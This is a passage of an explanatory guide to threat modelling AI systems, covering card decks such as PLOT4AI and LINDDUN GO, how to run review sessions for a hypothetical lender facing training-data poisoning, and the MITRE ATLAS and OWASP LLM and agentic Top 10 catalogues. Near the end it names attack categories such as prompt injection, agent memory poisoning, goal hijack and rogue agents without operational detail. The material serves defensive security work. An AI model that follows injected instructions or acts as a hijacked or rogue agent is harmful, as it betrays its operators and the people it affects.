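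A team can also use such questions without cards. For *QB4AIRA* (2023), Lee, Perera and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, drew 293 questions from five existing frameworks for AI risk. They prioritised the questions and sorted them by Australia's AI ethics principles. Their later *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) is also meant to help organisations align with new regulations such as the EU's AI Act. The questions cover the stages from planning to monitoring, and users of an interactive version can filter them by lifecycle phase, risk category or evaluation method, according to CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment*.

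The bank has more than twice as many questions as PLOT4AI has cards, but one assessor can send each question to whoever knows the answer instead of gathering a group. This suits an organisation with dozens of AI systems. However, people then answer alone, so if the lender's data scientist writes "yes" to a question about fair training data, no lawyer is there to challenge the answer. CSIRO's own catalogue of responsible AI practices describes much the same trade-off in its entry *Card-based workshop*, which lists more efficient communication as the benefit of cards and "difficult to scale" as the drawback.

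### Open prompts

The Security Cards require the most work from participants. Denning and colleagues list twelve topics for an adversary's motivations, from curiosity to religion, but only eight for methods, one of which is simply "Technological Attack". Every dimension includes a card for something unusual, such as "Unusual Resources", which prompts the team to think beyond the list.

The cards "Money", "Inside Knowledge" and "Indirect Attack" might lead the lender's team to think of the dishonest broker, but the team would need someone who knows that the model retrains every month and that false records can shift it. Without that person, the team would more likely use the same cards to come up with a familiar crime, such as an employee selling applicants' bank details. That threat is also real, but the team could probably have thought of it without the cards.

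The deck dates from 2013, and its topics are not specific to AI. This matters less than it would for a list of techniques, because motives such as revenge do not go out of date. Open prompts are most useful for a system so new that no library has entries for it, such as an agent that negotiates loan terms with agents from other companies. They are also a good way to end a session that used a more specific deck, because they help the team look for threats that deck's author missed.

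The licence does not allow people to share adapted versions, which is an obstacle for anyone who wants to publish an AI edition. Elevation of MLsec has a more permissive licence, the same one PLOT4AI uses.

### Choosing a deck

The choice often depends on how much time a team has. If 33 LINDDUN GO cards take three hours, each takes about five and a half minutes. At that pace, PLOT4AI's 138 cards would take more than twelve hours and CSIRO's 293 questions nearly 27. Many cards will take less time because they clearly don't apply, but a team with one free afternoon should choose a small deck or select cards in advance.

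Some evidence favours short, frequent sessions. At Admincontrol, problems found in small sessions during each sprint (a short cycle of development work) took about three months to resolve on average, while some from the large annual sessions took nearly three years. Sydseter concludes that large sessions fill the backlog with fixes that nobody gets round to. The annual sessions may have found harder problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

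Some people will also object to playing a game at work. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Shostack handled this by asking the group to try it for 15 minutes and then decide whether it was working. If that fails, the group can use PLOT4AI or LINDDUN GO, which do not depend on points or tricks.

In the table below, the times for Elevation of MLsec, Cornucopia and LINDDUN GO follow the sessions described above. The others are rough estimates.

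| Type of system | Main worry | Expertise in the room | Time available | Deck that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the team trains itself | Security | Data scientists, with someone who can judge an attack | About an hour per game | Elevation of MLsec |
| Application built on a language model or an agent | Security | Developers, with some security experience | A short session every sprint | Cornucopia's web deck with the language model or agent suit |
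| Any system that handles personal data | Privacy | Developers and a lawyer, with a privacy engineer for the measures | Several hours | LINDDUN GO |
| AI product at an early stage, or one bought from a supplier | Wider harm | Mixed group, no specialists needed | One or two hours | Thoughtworks' deck |
| System that makes or informs decisions about people | Wider harm, with privacy and AI-specific security | Mixed group that knows the design in detail | Several sessions | PLOT4AI, version 2.0 |
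| Many AI systems in one organisation | Wider harm and compliance | An assessor who can get answers from each team | Weeks, mostly in writing | CSIRO's question bank |
| New kind of system that the libraries do not cover | Security | At least one experienced security specialist | One or two hours | The Security Cards |

The lender fits more than one row. If it could use only one deck, it should choose PLOT4AI, because the security decks might never lead anyone to compare scores across districts. With another hour, it could also play Elevation of MLsec with the people who run the retraining. Sørensen suggests shuffling those cards together with Elevation of Privilege, which would also cover the web form and the loan officers' accounts.

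## How to run a design review with question cards

The lender has chosen PLOT4AI and now has to turn its 138 questions into a list of problems that somebody will fix. Barberá described her method a year before she released the deck, in a conference talk with Kim Wuyts, one of the researchers behind LINDDUN. *No Threat, No Sweat* (Wuyts and Barberá, 2021) reports on a machine learning project for fraud detection and behavioural analysis. The team discussed scenarios and questions on a video call, with slides and somebody taking notes. The talk left several points open, including how to rank the findings, but guides for security teams answer most of them.

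### Scope, diagram and people

Wuyts and Barberá begin by telling participants what the session is for and what to expect. This matters at the lender because a loan officer who hears that the team will discuss unfair decisions in the training data may think someone is auditing his old files.

The team then sets the scope, which can be the whole system or only the part it is about to change. Tufts University recommends a limited scope. A small review fits into one or two meetings and covers things the team can still change. But if the lender reviews only its new web form, false applications look like a nuisance. The team sees the damage only if it follows the records into the training data and next month's model. A reasonable compromise is to review the part that is changing and everything its data reaches. The first review of a system should cover all of it.

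The team also needs to know which of PLOT4AI's four phases it is in. Wuyts and Barberá compare these phases with five published descriptions of how data projects run, such as the industry standard CRISP-DM, so a team that follows one of those can find the matching phase. For example, exploring and preparing data both belong to the input phase. The output phase includes maintaining the model and eventually retiring it.

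The next step is to draw the data flow diagram. Tufts University suggests drafting it before the meeting, which saves time. *TW STRIDE Cue Cards*, a set of prompts for security workshops, has the team draw the system together at a whiteboard. This takes longer but exposes disagreements, such as when a developer believes that retraining uses only approved loans and a data scientist knows otherwise. As a compromise, one person can prepare a draft and leave the group 15 minutes to correct it. For an AI system, the draft should include the interfaces that other software uses to get the model's output, which *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* lists among the parts to map. Wuyts and Barberá also draw the machine learning libraries and the third parties that supply input. Numbering every part now makes it easier to say later where a threat is.

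A session needs at least four kinds of participant:

- A developer who knows how the system works, including the parts that differ from the documentation.
- A domain expert, here a loan officer who remembers how the lender made its decisions ten years ago.
- A lawyer or privacy specialist.
- Someone who speaks for the people the system affects, such as a debt adviser who has helped applicants after a refusal.

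Teams are most likely to leave out the last of these. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2022) collects criticisms of existing threat modelling methods, including that they may systematically miss threats that arise from gender, race, age or disability, or that fall on end users. A debt adviser may know that people in one district have stopped applying, which the lender's logs don't record.

People disagree about how many others to invite. In the course handout *Continuous Threat Modeling*, Tarandach recommends inviting as many interested parties as possible, from testers to management. He concedes that this demands a lot of a team but thinks the unexpected insights justify it. Barking Iguana's *The Workshop*, a guide on a personal website, recommends four to six people, including a facilitator who does not name threats. Six is probably the better limit for cards because a larger group would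 need more time for each one.

Guidance differs on whether to invite managers. *TW STRIDE Cue Cards* tells teams to invite product leaders for a rounded view. Obara (2023), in *How to prepare an effective threat modeling session*, advises against inviting managers because people may feel awkward about voicing concerns in front of them. Both concerns are reasonable, so the lender's head of lending could skip the discussion of the cards and join for the ranking, when the group needs someone who can commit money and staff.

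### Selecting cards and budgeting the time

At three minutes each, the 138 cards in PLOT4AI 2.0 take 6.9 hours. Wuyts and Barberá learned to stop a session after two hours at most, so the whole deck would need four sessions. For the first version, PLOT4AI's website advised teams to remove the cards that did not apply, go through all or most of the others during design, and hold no more than two sessions. Two two-hour sessions are enough for 80 cards, so a team keeping to that limit would have to drop 58 cards from version 2.0, compared with six of the 86 in the 2022 deck.

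A selection of 40 cards takes two hours at an average of three minutes per card. If ten of them need eight minutes of discussion each, the other thirty get only 80 seconds each. LINDDUN GO's cards can take five and a half minutes each, and at that pace 40 cards would take three hours and 40 minutes.

Two hours for the cards also leaves no time for anything else. Barking Iguana's *Threat Modelling*, a summary of the same workshop, allows 15 minutes each for the scope and diagram, for measures, and for owners and next steps. A realistic plan for 40 cards therefore has two sessions of two hours:

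- In the first, the group spends 15 minutes on the scope and diagram and 90 minutes on 30 cards, with 15 minutes in reserve.
- In the second, it spends 30 minutes on the last ten cards, 30 minutes on a sample of discarded ones, 15 minutes looking for threats without cards, and 45 minutes on ranking, measures and owners.

With six people, this takes 24 person-hours, plus preparation. An organisation with thirty such systems would need 720 person-hours and a facilitator for sixty sessions. CSIRO calls card workshops difficult to scale, which is clearly true of a procedure that needs several people in a room for each system. Its entry gives no figures, however, and the warning does not seem to be based on companies with many systems, since two of its three examples of known uses come from education, including a workshop for high school students. Wuyts and Barberá's project trained a group of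 "privacy champions" in threat modelling, which at least spreads the work of running sessions. Teams can also reuse answers about shared components, such as a common model store, if someone checks that the component is the same.

How the team cuts 138 cards to 40 matters more than the exact number. Filtering by category is quick and makes sense when another review covers the rest, but people may choose the categories they already understand. A security team that keeps only cybersecurity and privacy will leave out unfairness. It could also miss questions that don't sound like security, such as one from Wuyts and Barberá's sessions, "Do you use the output to feed the model?" The lender does, because decisions based on the model's scores become training data. Both the broker's trick and the old prejudice depend on this loop.

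Filtering cards by phase keeps the discussion focused on the current work. However, a team that ignores all output cards during design may not ask until late whether the model has to be explainable. That question also comes from those sessions, and Wuyts and Barberá note beside it that asking avoids rework.

It is safer to discard cards based on facts about the system. For example, the lender's model produces no images, has no agents and serves no children, so the team can discard cards that apply only to systems that do. If the team writes the relevant fact beside each discarded card, it will know which cards to bring back if the lender adds an agent. Two people from different fields should sort the cards and discard one only if they agree.

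The sample of discarded cards tests this sorting. Suppose the team discards 98 cards, ten of which would have revealed a real threat. If it draws ten of the 98 at random, it has about a 68 percent chance of drawing at least one of those. Half an hour spent on the sample therefore gives the team a fair chance of detecting bad sorting, though a clean sample does not prove that the sorting was good. If one card in the sample leads to a serious finding, the team should sort the rest again.

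### Reading, answering and recording

Packt's *How to play EoP*, part of a book on Elevation of Privilege, describes three ways to use that deck that also work for other cards. The group can play it as a game, discuss one suit card by card, or let people write down threats alone before comparing them. A game makes everybody contribute, because each player has to say something about their card. Discussing the cards in order is slower but shows clearly which ones the group has covered. Writing alone first keeps quiet people from just agreeing with whoever speaks first.

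Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, tried playing Elevation of Privilege online. Its *Gamified Threat Modeling* praises the collaboration but reports many false positives, sessions of two hours or more, and much more effort than a simpler workshop. The format may cause the false positives, since a player who needs a point has a reason to argue that a doubtful threat is real. The lender can avoid this incentive by going through the PLOT4AI cards in order and asking for written answers on the most contentious ones.

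For each card, someone reads the question and explanation aloud, and the group decides the answer for this system. The facilitator keeps time and asks for evidence. A card still unanswered after three minutes counts as "not sure". Wuyts and Barberá also advise removing duplicate questions. This is worth doing during selection, because a group that has just argued about a subject for eight minutes will not want to return to it.

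The group should record each threat against a named part of the diagram. Thoughtworks' *Agile Threat Modelling*, a guide for facilitators, has people follow the lines of the diagram and stick a note on the exact spot where the threat applies. Threat Dragon does the same on screen: the user selects an element and adds a threat to it. According to OWASP, a threat's title and type are always required. That is too little for a later reader. Liao and colleagues criticise several surveys of privacy attacks on generative AI because none identifies the condition for an attack, the data flow, the party responsible, the party at risk and the party that benefits. Apart from the last, which may not exist for a non-adversarial threat, these details are useful in any finding. One of the lender's might look like this:

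- Part: the flow of past decisions into the training data.
- Finding: the model learns from decisions in which officers turned down people from certain districts whatever their income.
- Condition: retraining uses decisions as well as repayments, and uses records from all years.
- Evidence: the loan officer's account and a sample of 50 old files.
- People at risk: applicants from those districts.
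- Party responsible: the lender.

The group should also record which cards led to no findings, and why. Threat Dragon users can mark a threat as not applicable and give a reason, and the same method works for cards.

### Ranking, owners and the next review

Wuyts and Barberá left open whether to rate each threat by impact and likelihood or to rank the findings from the discussion itself. Ratings allow comparison between systems, but likelihood is often a guess for AI systems. The lender, for example, has no statistics on how many brokers try to poison loan models. *TW STRIDE Cue Cards* uses a five-minute dot vote, in which people put marks beside the threats they consider most serious and the top three become actions. When everything looks critical, Barking Iguana has the group rank threats in strict order. It marks real disagreements with a question mark instead of settling them.

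Voting can underrate threats that harm outsiders. If four of six people work for the lender's technical departments, a threat that loses the lender money will probably rank above one that causes applicants to lose a home. One remedy is to rank the threats twice, once by damage to the lender and once by damage to the people it affects, and to act on the top of both lists. Breaches of the law should not be put to a vote.

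Most teams identify the threats and stop there, according to the talkweb.eu blog post *A convenient guide to starting you on Threat Modeling*. It recommends putting each threat on the team's task list with a plan, a deadline and a criterion for whether the fix has worked. For the prejudiced training data, the criterion could be that scores at the same income differ between districts by less than an agreed amount. Cornucopia's rules likewise end with turning threats into specifications and test cases.

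Each measure also needs an owner. Wuyts and Barberá asked whether to assign one owner per threat or per sprint. A sprint's owner is close to the work and can see how several fixes fit together, but a finding still open when the sprint ends may have no owner. One owner per threat is better for anything that takes months, such as reviewing twenty years of decisions. Barking Iguana has the group name an owner for each of the main measures and write down the risks it accepts. A team that doesn't write down those risks may forget that it discussed them.

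The last step is to decide what date or change will trigger a repeat. *TW STRIDE Cue Cards* has the team review the actions after 30 days, ask why any are unfinished, and then start again. Equinor's *Getting Started* recommends a new review for new systems, for changes such as a new integration or data flow, and at regular intervals. The lender retrains its model every month and cannot hold two sessions for each new version. It could instead run automatic checks on each version, repeat the training data cards when it adds a source of data, and repeat the whole selection once a year or when it uses the model for a new kind of loan. A new version of the deck is another good trigger.

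### Signs that a review went wrong

The record of a failed session often shows that it failed, most clearly through a column of reassuring answers with no evidence beside them. "Yes, we can trace our training records" may describe a database that somebody checked last week or an intention from the project plan. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, sets a useful limit in its questionnaire for organisations, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). Anyone who can describe what they do but cannot point to a document, policy or metric must not score above the second of five stages. A card review can similarly treat a reassuring answer without evidence as "not sure".

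Another bad sign is a finding that would be equally true of any other company. Nobody can fix "AI models can be biased", because it names no group, data or part of the system. Such a finding usually means the group discussed the subject of the card and forgot its own design. Cornucopia gives players a point only for a threat that is valid for the application under review, and a facilitator can apply the same test without points. If the finding would still be true with another company's name and part number in place of the lender's, the group has to try again.

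It is harder to tell afterwards that one person dominated a session. The findings may all lie in that person's field, such as fifteen on security and none on how officers use the score. The notes may also record no disagreement, which is suspicious if a lawyer, a developer and a debt adviser discussed 40 questions. Wuyts and Barberá found it harder to give everyone a voice in online sessions. The facilitator can ask people to answer in turn, starting with whoever has the least authority, and keep a tally of who has spoken.

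A group that treats the deck as a complete list will record only threats that the cards already cover. PLOT4AI had 86 cards in April 2025, and a month later Barberá published a version with 138. A team that conscientiously answered all 86 could still have missed threats from agents, which existed before the cards about them did. The lender's plan therefore leaves 15 minutes without cards. It is acceptable for the group to find nothing in that time, as long as the record shows that it tried.

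Finally, the owner column may be empty or list only "the team" or "IT", and such findings tend to stay open. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes by picking three findings at random and asking the people named what they have done since.

### Whether PLOT4AI is a method

Even if a session avoids all of these failures, Liao and colleagues' objection still applies. They argue that PLOT4ai has no methodology, by which they mean a concrete process that practitioners follow to identify threats in a specific model of a system. However, PLOT4ai's README lists "a threat modeling methodology" among the library's contents.

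The documented steps partly support both. PLOT4AI's website has instructions on removing cards, when to go through the others and how many sessions to hold. Wuyts and Barberá add a diagram, four phases, a question for each scenario and a record of the threats. A team that follows these steps will finish with a list of findings. The project is a methodology if the word means an ordered set of steps for running a review.

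Liao and colleagues are right on the point they make, but the steps do not connect the questions to the diagram. If the lender swapped its diagram for one of a hospital's chatbot, the same 138 questions would apply, apart from any that somebody removed by judgement, and there would be no rule for matching a particular arrow to a particular card. With LINDDUN GO's hotspots, a different diagram gives the players different places to check.

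They have a stake in the comparison, since they work at the university that developed LINDDUN and are explaining why they chose to build on it. Two of their reasons, that anyone may extend LINDDUN and that Threat Dragon supports it, are also true of PLOT4AI. Their framework adds 100 examples about generative AI to LINDDUN's knowledge base but, like LINDDUN, has no category for unfairness.

A systematic method is also harder to use. Liao and colleagues had three threat modelling researchers analyse a chatbot for a human resources department with LINDDUN PRO, a more thorough version of the method, and then had two practitioners review the result. They intend their framework for software engineers without deep knowledge of generative AI, but experts also did the validation. The study therefore doesn't show that a debt adviser and a loan officer could do the same in two afternoons.

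The lender can close much of the gap by walking each card along its diagram. After reading a question, the group follows the five arrows and asks at each one whether the problem could arise there. The question "Can we trace each training record to its origin?" shows the difference. Asked about the system as a whole, the data scientist would probably say "mostly", and the group would move on. Along the arrows, the answers are more specific:

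- From the applicant to the scoring service: the form records an email address, but nobody verifies that the applicant exists.
- From the credit bureau: the contract says where the data comes from, but the lender has never checked.
- From the model store to the scoring service: no training records pass here.
- From the decision to the training data: records from before 2015 do not name the officer.
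- From the training data to the new model: the retraining process does not log which records it used.

One card has now produced four findings, each tied to a specific place in the design. This can also happen in Elevation of Privilege because, according to Packt, other players can suggest more places where a threat applies after the first player has found one.

Applying each of forty cards to each of five arrows takes 200 checks, which leaves 36 seconds for each in a two-hour session. Many take only a second or two, as with the model store above. Threat Dragon's table of categories is too coarse to decide safely which checks to skip, because it would rule out ethics questions at the scoring service.

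Going through the cards finds more places where the deck's threats apply, but it does not produce threats that the deck lacks. Two groups with the same diagram may also disagree about where a card applies. A second pass that starts from the diagram helps with the missing threats. After finishing the cards, the group looks for parts of the diagram without any findings and asks what could go wrong there. For example, if nobody has attached anything to the loan officer, the group might realise that officers under time pressure accept every score. That threat comes from the design, as Liao and colleagues want, but the group has to think of it without the help of a rule.

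### The case for fast, cheap methods

Shostack would probably consider this dispute less important than whether a team does any review at all. In *Fast, Cheap, Good*, he points out that many organisations do no security work, so the realistic alternative to a quick method is often nothing. People accept what is good enough and have limited patience for security tasks, and they resist a method more when it takes more effort.

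Shostack also argues that finding a flaw takes some mixture of knowledge about the system and knowledge about security. He imagines a perfect examiner who finds any flaw when given enough of both. He calls flaws that need little of one or the other "light" flaws. His example is a user interface designer who knew the interface well but was no security expert, and who worked out how to impersonate another user with misleading Unicode symbols. Shostack thinks conventional methods try to capture every flaw and underestimate the effort this takes. If developers and designers caught the light flaws themselves, experts could concentrate on the rest.

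This fits question cards well, because a card supplies some of the missing expertise and the people in the room know the system. Shostack also says, according to Dark Reading's *Let's Play Raising the Stakes for Threat Modeling With Card Games*, that cards spare people from thinking like an attacker. The lender's old prejudice is arguably a light flaw, because a loan officer with a long memory can describe it when asked the right question, although measuring its effect takes a data scientist. The poisoning is heavier, because someone has to see that a public form, a missing check and monthly retraining together make an attack possible.

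The argument for quick methods supports using a selection of cards better than using the full deck. Shostack places Elevation of Privilege, which takes about an hour, among the slower of these methods. By that standard, reviewing 40 PLOT4AI cards over two sessions is not especially quick, and a 6.9-hour review of the full deck is long.

Shostack calls the work highly preliminary. He has no data on how many flaws are light, and he grants that they could be spread evenly, in which case a quick method would miss most of what matters. His evidence that the methods work is largely anecdotes and a small exploratory study. He also finds the quality of their results hard to judge. If an organisation fixes a threat, that is some indication that it was worth finding, but an organisation can have good reasons to delay fixing a serious problem. In a list of research questions on the Shostack + Friends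 Blog, he asks how structured methods compare with fast, low-effort ones and what the extra effort adds.

"Better than nothing" is a fair standard for a small shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours, but not for a lender that decides who can borrow. The lender has the money, and probably the legal duty, to do more, so it should compare a two-hour session with a proper review. Shostack accepts that a technique's usefulness depends on its context.

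He also considers the objection that bad security could drive out good, and answers that cheap clothes do not stop people from buying designer ones. The comparison is weak because someone who buys a cheap coat knows what they have bought, whereas a manager who sees a finished card review may believe the lender has dealt with its threats and refuse to pay for a specialist. The team can make that less likely by listing at the top of its findings the cards it used, the time it spent on them and the threats it left for someone else to examine.

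## How MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists are built

Specialists who examine the attacks left over from a card session will usually start from MITRE ATLAS or one of the OWASP lists. Entries in these catalogues are selected differently from those in PLOT4AI, which depend largely on Barberá's judgement. MITRE looks for evidence that an attack works, each OWASP Top 10 is limited to ten entries, and OWASP's AI Exchange is meant to cover everything. A threat's absence from a catalogue can therefore have little to do with how dangerous it is.

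### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. ATLAS has four kinds of entry:

- A tactic is a goal that an attacker has at some stage of an attack, such as learning about the target or getting data out of it.
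- A technique is a means of reaching such a goal, such as publishing a corrupted dataset that other people will train on. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a defensive measure, with links to the techniques it counters.
- A case study describes an attack, either a real incident or a demonstration by researchers, in terms of the techniques involved.

The ATLAS website shows the tactics as columns of a matrix, with techniques listed under each. The columns roughly follow the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact, so a technique's position doesn't indicate how serious it is. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK. According to Akto, a security company, two are new: AI Model Access (getting some way to use or inspect the model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack tailored to the model).

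ATLAS is most useful for working out what an attacker would have to do and where to stop them. The lender's dishonest broker has to prepare false records, get them into the training data and then profit from the changed scores. All of this would probably be a single threat on a question card. When the steps are listed separately, the team can see that it only has to block one of them to stop the attack.

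MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research group with industry members, used ATLAS this way to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The team matched the behaviour it saw to tactics and techniques, drew the flow of the attacks, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. A control against one of these techniques could stop several attacks at once.

Shared names also help people discuss a design. In its April assessment of ATLAS, Thoughtworks (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. It suggests using ATLAS to support threat modelling.

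### What counts as evidence

Since version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025, ATLAS has recorded how much evidence there is for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise (an authorised attack to test defences) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
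- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Some techniques in ATLAS have been shown only in laboratory experiments, although people often describe it as a record of real attacks. Akto, for example, writes that every documented technique traces to something that actually happened, which is true only if those experiments count. A reviewer who tells a manager that a technique is "in ATLAS" should therefore also give its level. Even "realized" means only that the technique has worked against somebody, which may have little bearing on a lender with a different kind of model.

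Anyone can propose an entry to ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new procedures for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies. Much of the recent material came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) started in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Siemens and five banks, contributed to its latest phase. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS version 5.0.0.

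These contributors see many attacks, but they have their own views about which ones matter, and some sell the defences. None of the sixteen groups represents people who are refused loans, which would be a serious weakness in a deck about harm but matters less in a catalogue of attacks.

ATLAS has grown quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the full counts for version 5.1.0, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives the same numbers of tactics and techniques. The newest figures are in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an article by EC-Council, a security training company.

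| Version or date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | Probably in the 170 | 35 | 57 |

EC-Council's figure of "170 techniques" probably includes sub-techniques. Version 5.1.0 already had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined, and Cunningham and Dotter count a little over 45 additions of both kinds from the latest phase of Secure AI. If that is right, the total grew by about half in less than a year. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so a review that cites ATLAS needs to give the version or at least the date, as a PLOT4AI review does.

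### From a technique to a judgement about a system

The lender may know that a technique exists without knowing whether it would work on its own system. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) accept that ATLAS supports systematic coverage of what attackers do, but point out that it has no procedure for drawing a conclusion from the evidence about a system. Liao and colleagues make a similar complaint about PLOT4AI.

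The mitigations are too general to fill this gap. For poisoned public datasets, EC-Council summarises the advice as validating data before use and keeping a history of the dataset and a list of the AI components in use. A lender that checked only whether each application form was complete could claim to validate its data, and the broker's applications would pass that check.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a procedure around ATLAS:

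1. An assessor inspects files such as build logs, configuration settings and vulnerability scans, and scores each security control from 0 to 3, with 3 the strongest.
2. A mapping written by people connects these controls to ATLAS's mitigations.
3. Fixed rules turn the scores into a feasibility level for each technique, also from 0 to 3. A higher level means that an attacker could carry out the technique more easily.

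They tried this on five open-source AI projects. Then they gave a chosen set of controls the top score, without changing the software, and reran the rules. The number of techniques at feasibility level 0 rose from two to nine for KServe and from none to nine for vLLM, both systems for running AI models. The worst result stayed the same because some techniques depended on controls outside the chosen set.

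This improvement does not show that the controls would stop a real attacker, because the researchers had already proved that, under their rules, stronger controls can never make a technique more feasible. The test does show that the calculation responds to the scores, and that fixing several problems may leave the most serious one untouched. The second step also depends on judgement, so two organisations could start from the same version of ATLAS and reach different conclusions.

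### Cisco's criticisms

In December 2025, Cisco criticised ATLAS for gaps on content safety (harmful or offensive output from a model) and agent orchestration (the coordination of several agents and their tools). It also considered a catalogue of documented attacks backward-looking. Cisco was presenting its own framework at the time and had an interest in finding gaps, so its criticisms are worth checking against what MITRE has published.

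The point about content safety seems to hold. MITRE describes its 2026 additions mainly in terms of agents and language models as targets, and ATLAS still defines its entries by what an adversary does. Its scope includes an attacker causing a model to produce harmful text, but not a chatbot giving a distressed customer dangerous advice without any attacker, or the lender's unfair model. This limit is reasonable for a security catalogue, and is a problem only if a team uses ATLAS as its whole list of threats.

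The criticism about agents was already partly out of date when Cisco made it. Version 5.0.0 had added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, 11 of which have "agent" in their names. They include corrupting an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to take data out. But these additions mostly concern one agent and the things attached to it, whereas orchestration is about what happens between agents. MITRE has expanded this part of ATLAS since then, so a team that runs several cooperating agents should check whether the current matrix covers attacks in which one agent misleads another.

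ATLAS adds an attack only after somebody has shown that it works. The "feasible" level admits attacks that have only worked in research, so MITRE does not have to wait until an attack has been used against a real victim. Monthly releases and a new series of rapid reports on incidents should also shorten the delay before an attack is listed. Even so, ATLAS has no entry for an attack that nobody has tried.

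### The Top 10 for language model applications

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a much shorter list, meant to show people who build software on large language models which risks to deal with first. On its page for *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published on 3 August 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project promises explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations for developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. Each entry is a broad kind of risk and could cover many ATLAS techniques.

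The order below is the one that SC Media, a security trade publication, reports.

| 2026 | Entry | Meaning in brief | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model do something its operator did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system reveals personal or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The model has more freedom or permissions than its task needs | 6 |
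| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or exhausts capacity | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People rely on false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Instructions or other hidden material become visible | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
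| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The store from which the model retrieves documents has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The ten subjects are largely the same as in 2025, but some entries now cover more. Invicti (2026), a security scanner company, reports that the prompt injection entry now includes attacks that work across different kinds of input or persist in a system's memory. The entry on system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, has a new name and a wider scope.

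The code LLM05 meant Improper Output Handling in OWASP's 2025 list and means Data and Model Poisoning in the 2026 list. If a finding is marked "LLM05" without a year, an engineer could fix the wrong problem.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

In earlier editions, the order depended on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project compared their vote with records of actual incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639, or 86 percent, had enough detail to be sorted.

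The vote still provides most of the order, according to Invicti, and the data led to some changes. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a software vendor's guide, explains the main ones:

- Excessive Agency rose by three places because the vote and the incidents agreed.
- Misinformation rose by two places because of the incidents, although the experts had ranked it lower.
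- Unbounded Consumption rose by four places because of practitioners' experience with the cost of running models.

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few recorded incidents involve it. The experts may have overrated an attack they hear about constantly. The records may also understate it, because a company that loses customer data through an injected instruction may report only the loss, which looks like information disclosure. Incident counts are also a poor guide to attacks that are about to become common. Keeping prompt injection near the top was sensible on balance, but the incident data does not establish that it belongs in first place.

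Misinformation differs because a model can give false information without any help from an attacker, so voters who work in security might well give it less attention. It probably rose partly because the project included a database of AI harm, while vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that attackers can exploit. A different mix of databases might have changed the order again. The classifiers will also have sorted some records wrongly.

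The comparison did not always confirm the vote. The project's leaders write in the 2026 document, which Invicti quotes, that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did."

People who comment on the result often have a commercial interest in it. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) press release for the new edition quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity as saying that the rise of Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start." He may be right, because the experts and the data agree most clearly on this point. But Zenity sells security for agents and also helped write agent techniques for ATLAS, so if both catalogues give agents more space, they are not fully independent confirmations of the risk.

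The ranking is a weak guide for a team reviewing its own system, because it describes language model applications in general and doesn't show how far apart the entries are. Suppose the lender starts using a language model to write its refusal letters, and the model has no tools and sees only one applicant's file. Excessive Agency, ranked third, would hardly matter, but Misinformation, ranked seventh, could be the main problem if the letters give applicants false reasons for a refusal and they act on them.

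Because the list is limited to ten entries, a risk can also drop off it without becoming less dangerous. Improper Output Handling has gone from fifth to last. If it is left off the next list, software that runs a model's output without checking it will be as unsafe as before.

Most importantly for the lender, this list is about language models. The lender's scoring model predicts repayment from income and credit history and may be nothing like one. Data and Model Poisoning is a fair description of the broker's trick, but OWASP chose and ranked the ten entries for another kind of system. If the lender relied on this list to review its scoring model, most of the examples and measures wouldn't fit.

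### The list for agents

CyberSaint describes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a ranking too. Its ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

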